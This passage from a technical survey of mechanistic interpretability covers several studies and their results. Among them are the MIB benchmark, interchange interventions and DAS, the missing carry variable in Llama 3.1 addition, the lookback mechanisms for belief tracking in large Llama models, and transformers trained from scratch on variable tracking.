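Wang and colleagues developed their causal model of IOI by studying one network closely. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) instead fixed a causal model in advance for each of five tasks, then measured how well various search methods could find its variables in four language models. They built the benchmark to rank search methods, but it also provides some evidence on model size because it applies the same causal models to networks with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters.

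### Five tasks and their causal models

- **Color questions.** The prompt states a fact ("A box is brown"), asks for the color and lists four lettered options. The causal model finds the place of the right option, from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter at that place.
- **Science questions.** These are grade-school questions from a test called ARC, in the same format and with the same causal model.
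- **Two-digit addition.** The causal model adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if they come to 10 or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits.
- **Facts about cities.** The causal model has separate variables for a city's country, continent and language, and outputs the one that the prompt asks for. The task comes from an earlier benchmark, RAVEL.
- **IOI.** The variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name.

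A swap can separate the two variables in the color questions. Suppose brown is the fourth option in the base, so the answer is D. In the source, the right option is third and the letters are E, Z, F and L, so the answer is F. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer C, the third letter in the base, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer F. The causal model treats finding the right option as a single step, so even a perfect fit on the science questions would not show how the network finds it.

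Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with less flexible methods. The simplest swaps the whole activation vector. The others learn which neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features to swap. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of features, with only a few active at once. DAS generally scored highest, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

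The table gives the DAS scores. All except the IOI scores are IIAs in percent, averaged over layers and kinds of source input, with the best layer in parentheses. The tests use only inputs that the network answers correctly.

| Task and variable | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color questions: place | – | 78 (100) | 77 (93) | 77 (91) |
| Color questions: letter | – | 86 (95) | 95 (97) | 94 (100) |
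| Science questions: place | – | – | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Science questions: letter | – | – | 88 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Addition: carry | – | – | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Cities: continent | – | – | 75 (85) | 75 (83) |
| Cities: country | – | – | 57 (67) | 58 (64) |
| Cities: language | – | – | 62 (70) | 63 (70) |
| IOI: position (squared error) | 2.20 | – | – | – |
| IOI: identity (squared error) | 2.08 | – | – | – |

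### Which scores bear on size

Only the color questions cover three network sizes. The place is a more useful variable than the letter, because the letter is the network's answer, and swapping the whole vector at the end of the last layer always transfers the answer. DAS swapped 16 dimensions for the place in every network. Across the three networks, which span a 16-fold range of sizes, the average score is practically the same, while the best-layer score falls from 100% to 93% to 91%.

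That fall may not reflect a slight loss of fit, because the tests leave out wrong answers, which probably made Qwen2.5's test easier. Some of the sources replace A to D with random letters, and Qwen2.5 answers 52% of such questions correctly, Gemma 2 70% and Llama 3.1 90%. Each test set also has only 50 questions, and the three networks come from different families.

Swapping the whole vector produces a larger difference between the networks. For the place, the best-layer scores are 99%, 77% and 68% from the smallest network to the largest. So at some point in Qwen2.5, changing the whole vector affects only the place, whereas in the larger networks the same vector also carries other information. DAS can mostly separate the place from that other information, which is why its scores differ less. Results from three networks are not enough to tell whether this mixing comes from size or from the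 model family.

For the science questions and cities, the average scores of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are within two points of each other. The fit doesn't get worse in the larger network, but it is weak in both for the country variable, which averages only 57% and 58%. A swap with no effect would score about 50%, because half of the city swaps should leave the answer unchanged. DAS also swapped an eighth of the vector's dimensions in this task, so it swapped more dimensions in the larger network.

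The IOI scores can't be compared across models, because Mueller and colleagues ran the test only on GPT-2 small. They relied on the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found in that model. The scores can't be compared with IIA either, because they measure the squared error of the predicted logit difference. An error of 2.20 means that predictions typically miss by about 1.5, which is large compared with the average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on their own sentences.

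### The missing carry

Addition is the benchmark's clearest failure. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, only the base has a carry, so swapping in the source's carry should change the network's answer from 42 to 32. The carries differ in every pair in half of the test set and in about half of the pairs in the rest, so a swap with no effect would score about 25%.

Llama 3.1 gets 96% of the sums right, but DAS reached an IIA of only 65% in the model's best layer. Mueller and colleagues call this a faint sign of success and consider Gemma 2's results to be at chance. The gap between the two models is poor evidence about the effect of size, because Llama 3.1 represents a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma 2 splits it into digits and gets only 65% of the sums right.

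Mueller and colleagues suggest that the failure may have occurred because the networks have no carry variable, or because they encode it in a non-linear way that a rotation can't isolate. Another possibility is that DAS missed a better linear solution. In Gemma 2, choosing among principal components scored 44% in the best layer, compared with 35% for DAS, which could use only 16 dimensions.

A later competition on the same benchmark partly tested the non-linear explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a version of DAS with a simple non-linear step. In Llama 3.1, this step raised the average score from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. For the carry, the average was 53% and the best layer scored 65%, no better than ordinary DAS. A much more flexible alignment map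 later produced a high score for the carry, but that alignment was spurious.

### Addition without a carry

The evidence for the first explanation comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which applies a different causal model to the same network, Llama 3.1 8B. The paper examines how the network answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums such as "6+8=". The proposed causal model, which has a variable for the sum but none for a carry, turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February.

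In a rival causal model, the network moves six steps around a circle of twelve months and reaches February without computing 14. This is plausible because Llama 3.1 arranges its activations for month names in a circle. Both causal models give the same answers, so the team tested them by swapping activations between tasks. They used DAS to find the directions that carry the output at layer 18, then moved the activations along those directions from a month question into a plain sum.

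The network output the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting those where it added 100 and gave 114 instead of 14. If it had computed only "February", there would have been no 14 to transfer. It also distinguished between sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. In the other direction, activations from "6+8=" made the network answer a month question with "February". For months, such swaps succeeded about as often as the network answers ordinary questions correctly.

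The errors fit this account too. Llama 3.1 correctly answers every month question where the sum is at most 12, but only 55% of those where the sum has to wrap around to January. When the team swapped in activations from month questions that the network got wrong, 63% of the swaps still produced the correct sum. In those cases, the network had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

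The team also worked out much of how the network adds. It represents a number as the positions of several clock hands, each of which goes round once every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. For 18 + 4, the hand with period 10 moves four steps on from 8 and ends at 2, the last digit of 22. Hands with longer periods distinguish 22 from 12 or 32. The network doesn't need to record separately that the ones digits add up to 10 or more. This would explain why nobody found a carry by using a rotation, although the team didn't test for a carry directly.

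This computation depends mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%.

In plain addition, the sum is also the answer, which any successful network has to represent eventually, so the 97% that DAS reached for it is not directly comparable to the 65% for the carry. The two numbers being added are a harder test. Just before the 28 neurons act, the IIA for these two numbers is 93% to 99% in the questions about months, weekdays and hours, but only 62% and 64% in plain addition. The new causal model therefore still fits plain addition only partly, and its main support comes from the swaps between tasks.

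To steer the network's answers with the clock hands, the team had to make the hands ten times their normal length, so other information probably matters. The network also seems to number Monday as 5 instead of 1, which remains unexplained. The study covers only one network, so it can't show whether smaller or larger ones add in the same way.

### Combining causal models

A causal model can also score poorly overall because it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied this in a GPT-2 small model they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network made no errors on the task, so the low scores could not be due to wrong answers.

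The seven causal models tested for adding three numbers each have one intermediate variable: one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. The model with the total is trivial because it requires only that the network represent its answer somewhere. DAS could find each of the three numbers up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, only the trivial model fitted well, though the model with the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than those with the other two sums.

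Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different causal models apply to different inputs. For example, a combined model could add the first two numbers first when x is at most 3, add the last two first when x is 4 to 6, and make no claim about intermediate steps for larger values. They assigned the inputs as follows:

1. For each causal model, run the swaps between all pairs of inputs and record which ones succeed.
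2. Rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed.
3. Add inputs to a group in that order for as long as IIA within the group stays above a chosen threshold.
4. Keep the largest group that any causal model achieves, remove its inputs and repeat.
5. Assign whatever is left to the trivial causal model.

The threshold controls the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but no coverage, while using one non-trivial model for all inputs gives full coverage with accuracy equal to that model's IIA.

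For addition at layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single causal models at thresholds of 90% and above. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical formulas. With no failed swaps allowed, single causal models covered at most half of the formulas, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, single causal models covered all the formulas, so combining them did not increase coverage.

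These gains in IIA are measured only on swaps between inputs in the same group, so if two causal models each cover half of the inputs, the test excludes about half of all possible pairs. The procedure also chooses the groups using the same swaps that it then scores. Some improvement would be likely even if the groups didn't reflect any difference in how the network handles the inputs.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

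Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, address the second problem by checking whether they can predict the groups for new inputs. They start with inputs that the network answers correctly and a causal model that fits only partly. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

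The first example is a version of GPT-2 small that evaluates "(p and q) or r". The analysis deliberately began with a causal model whose only variable was the final answer. At an early location, this model reached an IIA of about 78%. In the bucket of inputs that it fitted well, "p and q" was nearly always false, so the answer depended only on r. This suggested that the location stored r and that "p and q" needed its own variable. Repeating the procedure on "p and q" separated p from q. The result also ruled out the possibility that the network computes the equivalent formula "(p or r) and (q or r)".

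The second example is entity retrieval in Gemma 2 2B with ten groups of entities, using the causal model that uses only position. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The well-fitted bucket mostly contained questions about the first three groups and the last one. This matches the weakness in the middle positions that Gur-Arieh and his co-authors found by inspecting each position. For new inputs, a classifier that used only the group's position selected a bucket with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%.

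The third example is less convincing. In Llama 3.1 8B, a version of DAS trained to isolate a city's language had an IIA of just 14%, but about 98% within each of two buckets, one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a swap that does nothing would pass, and the 98% is not evidence that the causal model fits those cities. The buckets are still useful for diagnosis, because they show that the supposed language variable fails whenever the language changes.

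The same attribute in the same network scored 70% in the best layer on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The two studies trained the search differently and tested it on different pairs. The gap from these choices is more than 50 points, far larger than any difference between model sizes in the benchmark.

### No abstraction, or the wrong one?

A causal model without a carry predicted the results of swaps in Llama 3.1 that the carry model couldn't describe, such as those between months and sums. Someone who tested only the carry might have concluded that Llama 3.1 adds in some diffuse way.

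A causal model may also fit only some inputs. Suppose it fits 80% of them perfectly, and every swap that involves one of the others fails. A swap then succeeds only if both the base and the source come from the 80%, so IIA is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A network in which every swap has a 64% chance of success, whatever the inputs, would get the same score. Bucketing the inputs could distinguish the first network, which the causal model mostly explains, from the second, which it may not explain at all.

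However, with enough candidates and enough groups of inputs, some combination will fit almost any network. A replacement should therefore be simple and also predict the results of swaps that were not used to choose it. The account of addition in Llama 3.1 largely meets this standard, because its causal model predicted the results of swaps between tasks even though the team had trained the directions on each task separately.

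Researchers could compare model sizes by giving every model in a family the same short list of causal models and the same accuracy threshold, then measuring how many new inputs each causal model covers. Degradation would lower the coverage of the whole list, while a change of algorithm would only move inputs from one causal model to another. Li and colleagues' three networks range from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter model, but each performs a different task, so their results can't show either pattern.

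## Studies of single models from 7 to 405 billion parameters

Several of the most detailed tests on large language models each examine a single network. Such a test can show that a short causal model fits the network, but not whether the fit improves or worsens with size, because there is no smaller network to compare it with. The researchers' choice of task also affects how good the fit looks.

### Price ranges in Alpaca

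In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They prompted Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two amounts, such as $3 and $8, and no otherwise. Alpaca made too many errors on very narrow and very wide ranges, so they used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, on which it was right 85% of the time.

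The team proposed four causal models, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

- Lower bound: one variable records whether the price is above the lower bound, and the last step checks the upper bound.
- Both bounds: two variables record the two checks, and the answer is yes if both are true.
- Midpoint: one variable holds the middle of the range, and the answer is yes if the price is within half the range's width of it.
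- Whole range: one variable holds both bounds, and the last step does all the comparing.

Suppose the base has a range of $3 to $8 and a price of $2, while the source has a range of $4 to $8 and a price of $9. Both answers are no. The source's price is above its lower bound, so swapping in the result of that check should change the base's answer to yes. Swapping in the source's midpoint, $6, should leave the answer at no, because the base's price is $4 away from that midpoint, which is more than $2.50, half the width of the base's range.

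Standard DAS would need a separate run for each number of dimensions a variable might occupy, and Alpaca's activation vector has 4,096. The team's new version, Boundless DAS, learns this number together with the rotation. Each variable gets a stretch of neighboring coordinates in the rotated vector, and gradient descent moves the ends of the stretch. The share of coordinate i that comes from the source is

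m(i) = sigmoid((i − start) / β) × sigmoid((end − i) / β)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The rest comes from the base. With a stretch from 0 to 100 and β = 10, coordinate 90 takes about 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 110 about 27%. Moving the end of the stretch slightly changes these shares slightly, which is what gradient descent needs. During training β shrinks, so the edges sharpen until each coordinate is either swapped or left alone. In successful runs, a variable ended up with 5–10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. In unsuccessful ones, the stretch shrank to nothing.

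The table gives the best IIA across the layers and tokens tested. The last column corrects for task accuracy, with the random rotation as the baseline.

| Causal model | Random rotation | Best IIA | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Both bounds | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Midpoint | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Whole range | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The two causal models with bound checks fit Alpaca about as well as its task accuracy allows, and the other two don't. Scores above 1 are possible because a swap sometimes corrects an answer that Alpaca would have got wrong. The results for the first two don't conflict, because the lower-bound model makes the upper check in its last step.

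All these scores are the best from three runs and many locations in the network, so the tests on new prompts matter more. The team trained a rotation for the lower-bound model on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.95, equal to Alpaca's accuracy on the new range. For the model with both bounds, IIA was 0.83 both when the team put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they replaced "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False". Alpaca's accuracy was 0.84 in both cases. With the new answer words, IIA dropped only in the last layers at the final token, where the network had probably begun computing the answer word.

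The team also ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B network with random weights, which can't do the task. IIA reached 69% at some tokens, close to the 66% that always giving the same answer would score, but fell to 0% on all the new prompts and on a second random network. The team expects very large networks to be more prone to such accidental fits. Alpaca's fit passed the same checks, so it is unlikely to be accidental.

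### The same roles after fine-tuning

Alpaca's two checks could already have been in LLaMA, or they could come from the fine-tuning. Nobody has settled this for price ranges, but Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) examined the equivalent question for entity tracking in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their texts, like those of Dai and colleagues, describe the contents of seven boxes. They compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions, one trained on conversations (Vicuna) and two on arithmetic (Goat and FLoat).

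Path patching in LLaMA-7B identified 72 attention heads, which fall into four groups. The first gathers information at the earlier mention of the queried box. The second finds the right object's position in the list, the third carries this position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth uses it to fetch the object. The team then tested the circuit's faithfulness by keeping only these 72 heads active in each network.

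| Network | Accuracy, whole network | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 0.00 or 0.01.

The team swapped the heads' outputs between texts with different boxes and objects to test what information the heads carry. In all four networks, the heads in the middle two groups mostly transferred the position of the correct object.

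The team also copied activations between models processing the same text. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved a step of the existing algorithm instead of creating a new algorithm.

However, a new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The circuits more than doubled in size while the size of the network and the roles of the heads stayed the same. This complicates the finding that larger Pythia models have larger circuits, because some of that growth could come from ability instead of model size.

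### Multiple-choice letters in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, turns knowledge of the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. They used six exam topics on which the model does particularly well. Thirty-two of its 5,120 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) together account for 80% of the total positive effect on the right letter's score. Replacing the outputs of all 45 components with those from a question with a different right answer moved most of the model's preference to that answer.

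The team sorted the heads by what they attend to:

- Correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right option and raise its score.
- Single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the right answer is.
- Uniform heads attend to all the letters about equally.
- Amplification heads seem to strengthen information that has already reached the end of the prompt.

Other heads in earlier layers move information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt, and the correct-letter heads use it to identify the right letter. A short algorithm describes what the correct-letter heads do. But most of the single-letter heads can't identify the right letter on their own, so even on a task with an obvious algorithm, part of the network's output comes from components that don't individually follow it.

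Three directions could replace the full query and key vectors in the correct-letter heads without weakening the heads' effect. In the space these directions span, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron. Three directions are to be expected, because any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The important question is whether the directions encode a letter or a place in the list, such as "second option".

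The team proposed that the three directions encode the correct letter's place in the list of options, and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introduction made no real difference. With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which measures how much probability the network gives the right letter. The queries and keys still pointed in similar directions but were shorter. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla did poorly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the directions encode partly the letter's place in the list and partly the familiar letters themselves.

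Chinchilla may still have a clean variable for the place of the right option. The team chose the three directions because they captured most of the variation in questions labelled A to D, and didn't train them on other labels. They point out that this makes a spurious fit less likely but a missed variable more likely. DAS later found the place of the right option in Llama 3.1 8B, in tests that included random letters.

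The result also cannot show a trend within the Chinchilla family, because the smaller versions could not answer lettered multiple-choice questions. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, which is chance, while the 70-billion version scored 68%. The smaller two also failed on questions that require no knowledge, such as which option matches a given word. The team suspects that multiple-choice questions were rare in Chinchilla's training data. That would explain why a Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters can answer lettered questions when the smaller Chinchilla models cannot.

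### How Llama 3 70B keeps track of beliefs

The most detailed causal model tested at this scale concerns stories about what people believe. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories with two characters, two containers and two contents. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The language model should answer that Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but that his belief about the cup is "unknown", because he didn't see Carla fill it.

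The proposed causal model uses ordering IDs, which record whether something is the first or second of its kind. These are the places in a list that Dai and colleagues had found in smaller models. Answering a question about Carla's cup takes five steps:

1. Each character, container and drink gets an ordering ID. Carla, the cup and coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", the network stores copies of the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup. These serve as an address. Next to them is the ordering ID of coffee itself.
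3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their ordering IDs move to the end of the prompt and serve as a pointer.
4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the ordering ID of the drink, "second".
5. That ordering ID then serves as a new pointer. Attention matches it to the second drink and brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. They suggest that a network might learn to work this way because it processes the story before the question, and storing addresses next to useful information takes less work than computing the answer to every possible question.

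To test the last two steps, they used a source with the sentences in the other order and new drinks. Its first sentence says that Carla fills her cup with tea, and its second gives Bob's drink. The question is still about Carla's cup, so the source's answer is "tea" and the base's is "coffee". They then replaced the base's whole activation vector at the last token of the prompt with the source's.

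If that vector already holds the answer, the output should be "tea". If it holds the ordering ID "first", the network should fetch the first drink in the base and output "beer", which is wrong for both questions. If it holds the name "Carla", the network should look up Carla in the base and still output "coffee". In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the output was consistently "beer" for swaps in layers 34 to 52. After layer 56, it was "tea" in all 80 test cases.

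The table lists the layers in which swaps had the predicted effects.

| Place in the prompt | Information | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs | 20–34 |
| Drinks in the story | The address and the drink's ordering ID | 33–38 |
| Last token | The ordering ID of the right drink | 34–52 |
| Last token | The drink itself | After 56 |

To test the address, the team replaced the activations at each drink with those at the same word in a version of the story with the sentences reversed. This changed only the order information, and the network gave the other drink. Swapping the ordering IDs of the characters and containers also reversed the answer, but only when the team held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the answer stayed the same, as expected, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. Switching both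 sets of tags had likewise restored the answers in Feng and Steinhardt's test of binding IDs.

These swaps are strong evidence because they don't depend on a flexible search. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the team also trained a mask that selects a small set of directions for each variable. Swapping only these directions gave matching results.

### When one character can see the other

In some stories, Bob can also observe Carla's actions, so he should know about the coffee. The team proposed a third lookback for this case, in which the model assigns a separate tag to the sentence about observing. They copied the activations from a story where one character can see another into one where the first cannot see the second.

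Swapping the activations at the sentence about observation changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the correct drink in layers 10 to 23. Swapping those at the question had the same effect after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither swap worked alone, but doing both together did. The team thinks the single swaps failed there because the pointer and address no longer match if only one of them changes.

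The evidence for this lookback is weaker than for the others. Swapping both places replaces most of what differs between the two runs, so it would work under almost any explanation. The gap between layers 24 and 31 could also appear if the network took several layers to copy the information across. The team is also unsure what this lookback retrieves, though blocking attention to earlier sentences suggests that it is the ordering ID of the observed character.

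### The same tests at 14 and 405 billion parameters

Prakash and colleagues repeated the interchange interventions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, using the same pairs of stories. They concluded that both networks use the same mechanism as the 70-billion-parameter one. To limit the computing required, they swapped only whole vectors and didn't search for the directions that carry each variable. The tests therefore support the order of the steps in the 405-billion-parameter network, but don't show how compactly it stores the variables.

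One good fit at this size is enough to show that a very large network can carry out a short, recognizable algorithm. It doesn't show that the fit is constant from 14 to 405 billion parameters. The three networks come from two families and ran at different numerical precisions. The team compared curves of IIA by layer but didn't report a corrected score for each network, so they could have missed a moderate difference in fit.

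The stories are also short. With three characters, containers and drinks, all three networks still solved the version in which nobody sees anyone else, but none consistently solved the version in which one character can see another. The team repeated the swaps on the easier version in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same lookbacks. A much longer story would be a harder test, because position alone poorly predicts the results of swaps in long lists.

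A preliminary check on BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, gave similar results in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The ordering ID of the answer was at the last token in layers 33 to 51, and the answer itself appeared after layer 59. But the directions that carried the information were quite different from those in the team's own stories. The same causal model can therefore fit two datasets even when an alignment map learned on one fails on the other. Someone who tested a large network only by transferring directions between datasets could wrongly conclude that the causal model fits poorly.

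*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that Gemma 12B and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters share a strategy for tracking boxes whose contents change during the text. The models don't seem to simply rebuild a complete record of the updated contents. The roles of the attention heads differ between the two families.

### Paintings, beliefs and the past

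A text can also give one object several values, as when a cup is blue in reality, green in a painting and red in someone's belief. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) proposed a causal model in which one part stores the values and the other, a router, selects which context to read from. They asked whether different kinds of context share one router.

The study used DAS to train eight directions that together change the answer for one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied them unchanged to others, such as beliefs and the past. A score of 0 means the directions worked no better than random ones, and 1 means they worked as well as on the original context. The average score was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The threshold for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was 0.7, so Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B only just passed,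 and some individual runs of both fell below it.

A further test shows that a causal model can be too simple even for a network of this size. The prompt gave a rule, such as "blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben." A causal model with a single variable for color predicts that changing that variable will change both the reported color and the recipient. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions trained to change the reported color always did so but never changed the recipient. Directions trained to change the recipient also always worked, but they changed the reported color only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the directions for the reported color also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

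Phrases such as "Alice used to believe" combine two contexts. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo 2 7B, the past belief had a different router from the present one. In Qwen2.5-14B, the two beliefs shared the directions that store the value. Steele and colleagues also ran some tests of stored values on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the largest model whose activations they examined. They ran different experiments at different sizes, so the results can't show whether the router changes as models grow. They tested only behavior in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B. Outside researchers can't swap activations in commercial models through public interfaces, which don't provide access to them.

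### The largest networks and the choice of tasks

The test on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct appears to be the largest published so far. Work on other kinds of network is smaller or addresses a different question. For example, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studied OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. It tested whether individual experts promote the words expected from their labels, such as "room" after "the elephant in the" for an expert that handles idioms. It did not test an algorithm with several variables.

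Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) studied how these steps affect instruction following by swapping activations in models of four sizes, including Qwen3 models. Each swap replaced the whole output of an attention layer, a feed-forward layer or a complete layer. Such swaps can show where a change in behavior arises, but they don't by themselves test a causal model. A causal model of a reasoning model would also have to cover the written steps, because some of the causal model's variables might be in the text instead of the activations.

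In every study of a large network described here, the researchers chose tasks or inputs that the network handles well, which is reasonable because a network that answers at random has no algorithm to find. But choosing tasks by accuracy probably also makes good fits more common. A network that is nearly always right on a simple, rule-based task is more likely to follow something close to the rule, while one that is right 60% of the time may combine several shortcuts, and there might be no short causal model that fits it. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good fit, though, as the missing carry in Llama 3.1 8B shows.

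This selection can be strict. Of the 15 models Prakash and colleagues considered for the belief study, only three were right more than 80% of the time both with and without observing, and the study then used only stories that these models answered correctly. If every study does this, networks of each size are tested only on tasks they already do well. Published fits could then look equally good at every size, even if the fit on any given task got worse as networks grew, or if larger networks handled their harder tasks in a much less orderly way.

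The belief study could become a proper comparison of sizes with little new work. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was excluded because it was right only 72% of the time on stories with observing. On stories without observing, it scored 95% and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 96%. Running the whole-vector swaps on both models, and on the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models if they score as well, would keep the task, model family and accuracy nearly constant while size increased tenfold.

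## Variable tracking: networks trained from scratch compared with pretrained models

Pretrained language models of different sizes often also differ in their training data, and outside researchers can't vary the two separately. But they can train small networks from scratch on a task they design. This lets them change the data while keeping the size fixed, or repeat the same swaps throughout training to see when an algorithm appears.

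Variable tracking suits this approach. The network reads a short program and has to output the value of one variable:

```
a = 3
b = a
c = 7
print b
```

The answer is 3. One causal model follows the chain from b to a to 3. A shortcut that outputs the number on the first line also gives 3 here, but it would fail if "c = 7" came first.

### How chain-following develops

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers on such programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a query. The answer is one to four steps, or hops, away from the queried variable, and other chains lead to wrong numbers. Training went through three phases:

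- Up to step 800, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time.
- From step 1,200 to 14,000, it was right 56% of the time. It mostly gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top.
- From step 34,000 to 105,400, accuracy rose to more than 99.9%.

Six runs with different random seeds all showed these phases.

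The team ran interchange interventions at many points in training to see what had changed inside the network. The source was the same program with a different number at the start of the chain, such as "a = 5". Each swap replaced the activation vector at one token and layer with the one from the source, and it succeeded if the output became 5. If the network follows the chain, the number should pass through the "a" in "b = a", so a swap there should work at some layer. That swap should do nothing if the network uses the shortcut, because the number should then go straight to the end of the program.

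In the second phase, the number reached the end of the program right after the first layer, as expected if the network used the shortcut. Swaps along the chain began to work later, first in one-hop programs and then in two-hop ones. In programs with three or four hops, they began to work even later and had weaker effects.

The network kept the first-line shortcut throughout training. When the answer was on the first line, swaps at the end of the program still worked more than 80% of the time in the fully trained network. The network had added chain-following for the cases where the shortcut fails, so the best causal model combines the two. This model also explains some of the network's errors. On programs much shorter or longer than those in training, accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on the first line but stayed high otherwise.

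The account of how the network follows chains is incomplete. In four-hop programs, the team could trace the number only through the second step. The network also handled chains of up to 13 hops, as long as the answer wasn't near the top of the program. It has fewer than 13 layers, so it can't be using a full layer for each hop.

These swaps mainly show where the number is, because the predicted output is always the source's answer. A further test separated the number from the variable's name. The team used classifiers to find 10 directions that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the name, then swapped one set at a time. The output changed as predicted in 92% of number swaps and 87% of name swaps. The team chose the directions without using the effects of the swaps, so these scores don't come from searching for directions that produce the predicted output.

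In early experiments, where programs had shorter chains or fewer distracting chains, networks solved the task with shortcuts, such as taking the answer from the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made sure each program contained several long chains.

### Changing the data at a fixed size

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb systematically varied the training data. They trained networks with GPT-2 small's settings to complete patterns of arbitrary words. After "dog cup dog, tree key", the answer is "tree" because the pattern is ABA, and after "dog cup cup, tree key", it is "key" because the pattern is ABB. The causal model's one variable records whether the third word plays role A or B, regardless of which word it is.

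They tested for this variable with a mean intervention, as Feng and Steinhardt had done for binding IDs. They added the average difference in activations between ABA and ABB prompts to every layer's activations at the third word of a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer that fits the other pattern. It is in effect an IIA in which every intervention should change the answer.

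| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 examples or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50, two patterns | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 500 or more, two patterns | Close to 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100, ten patterns | 95% |

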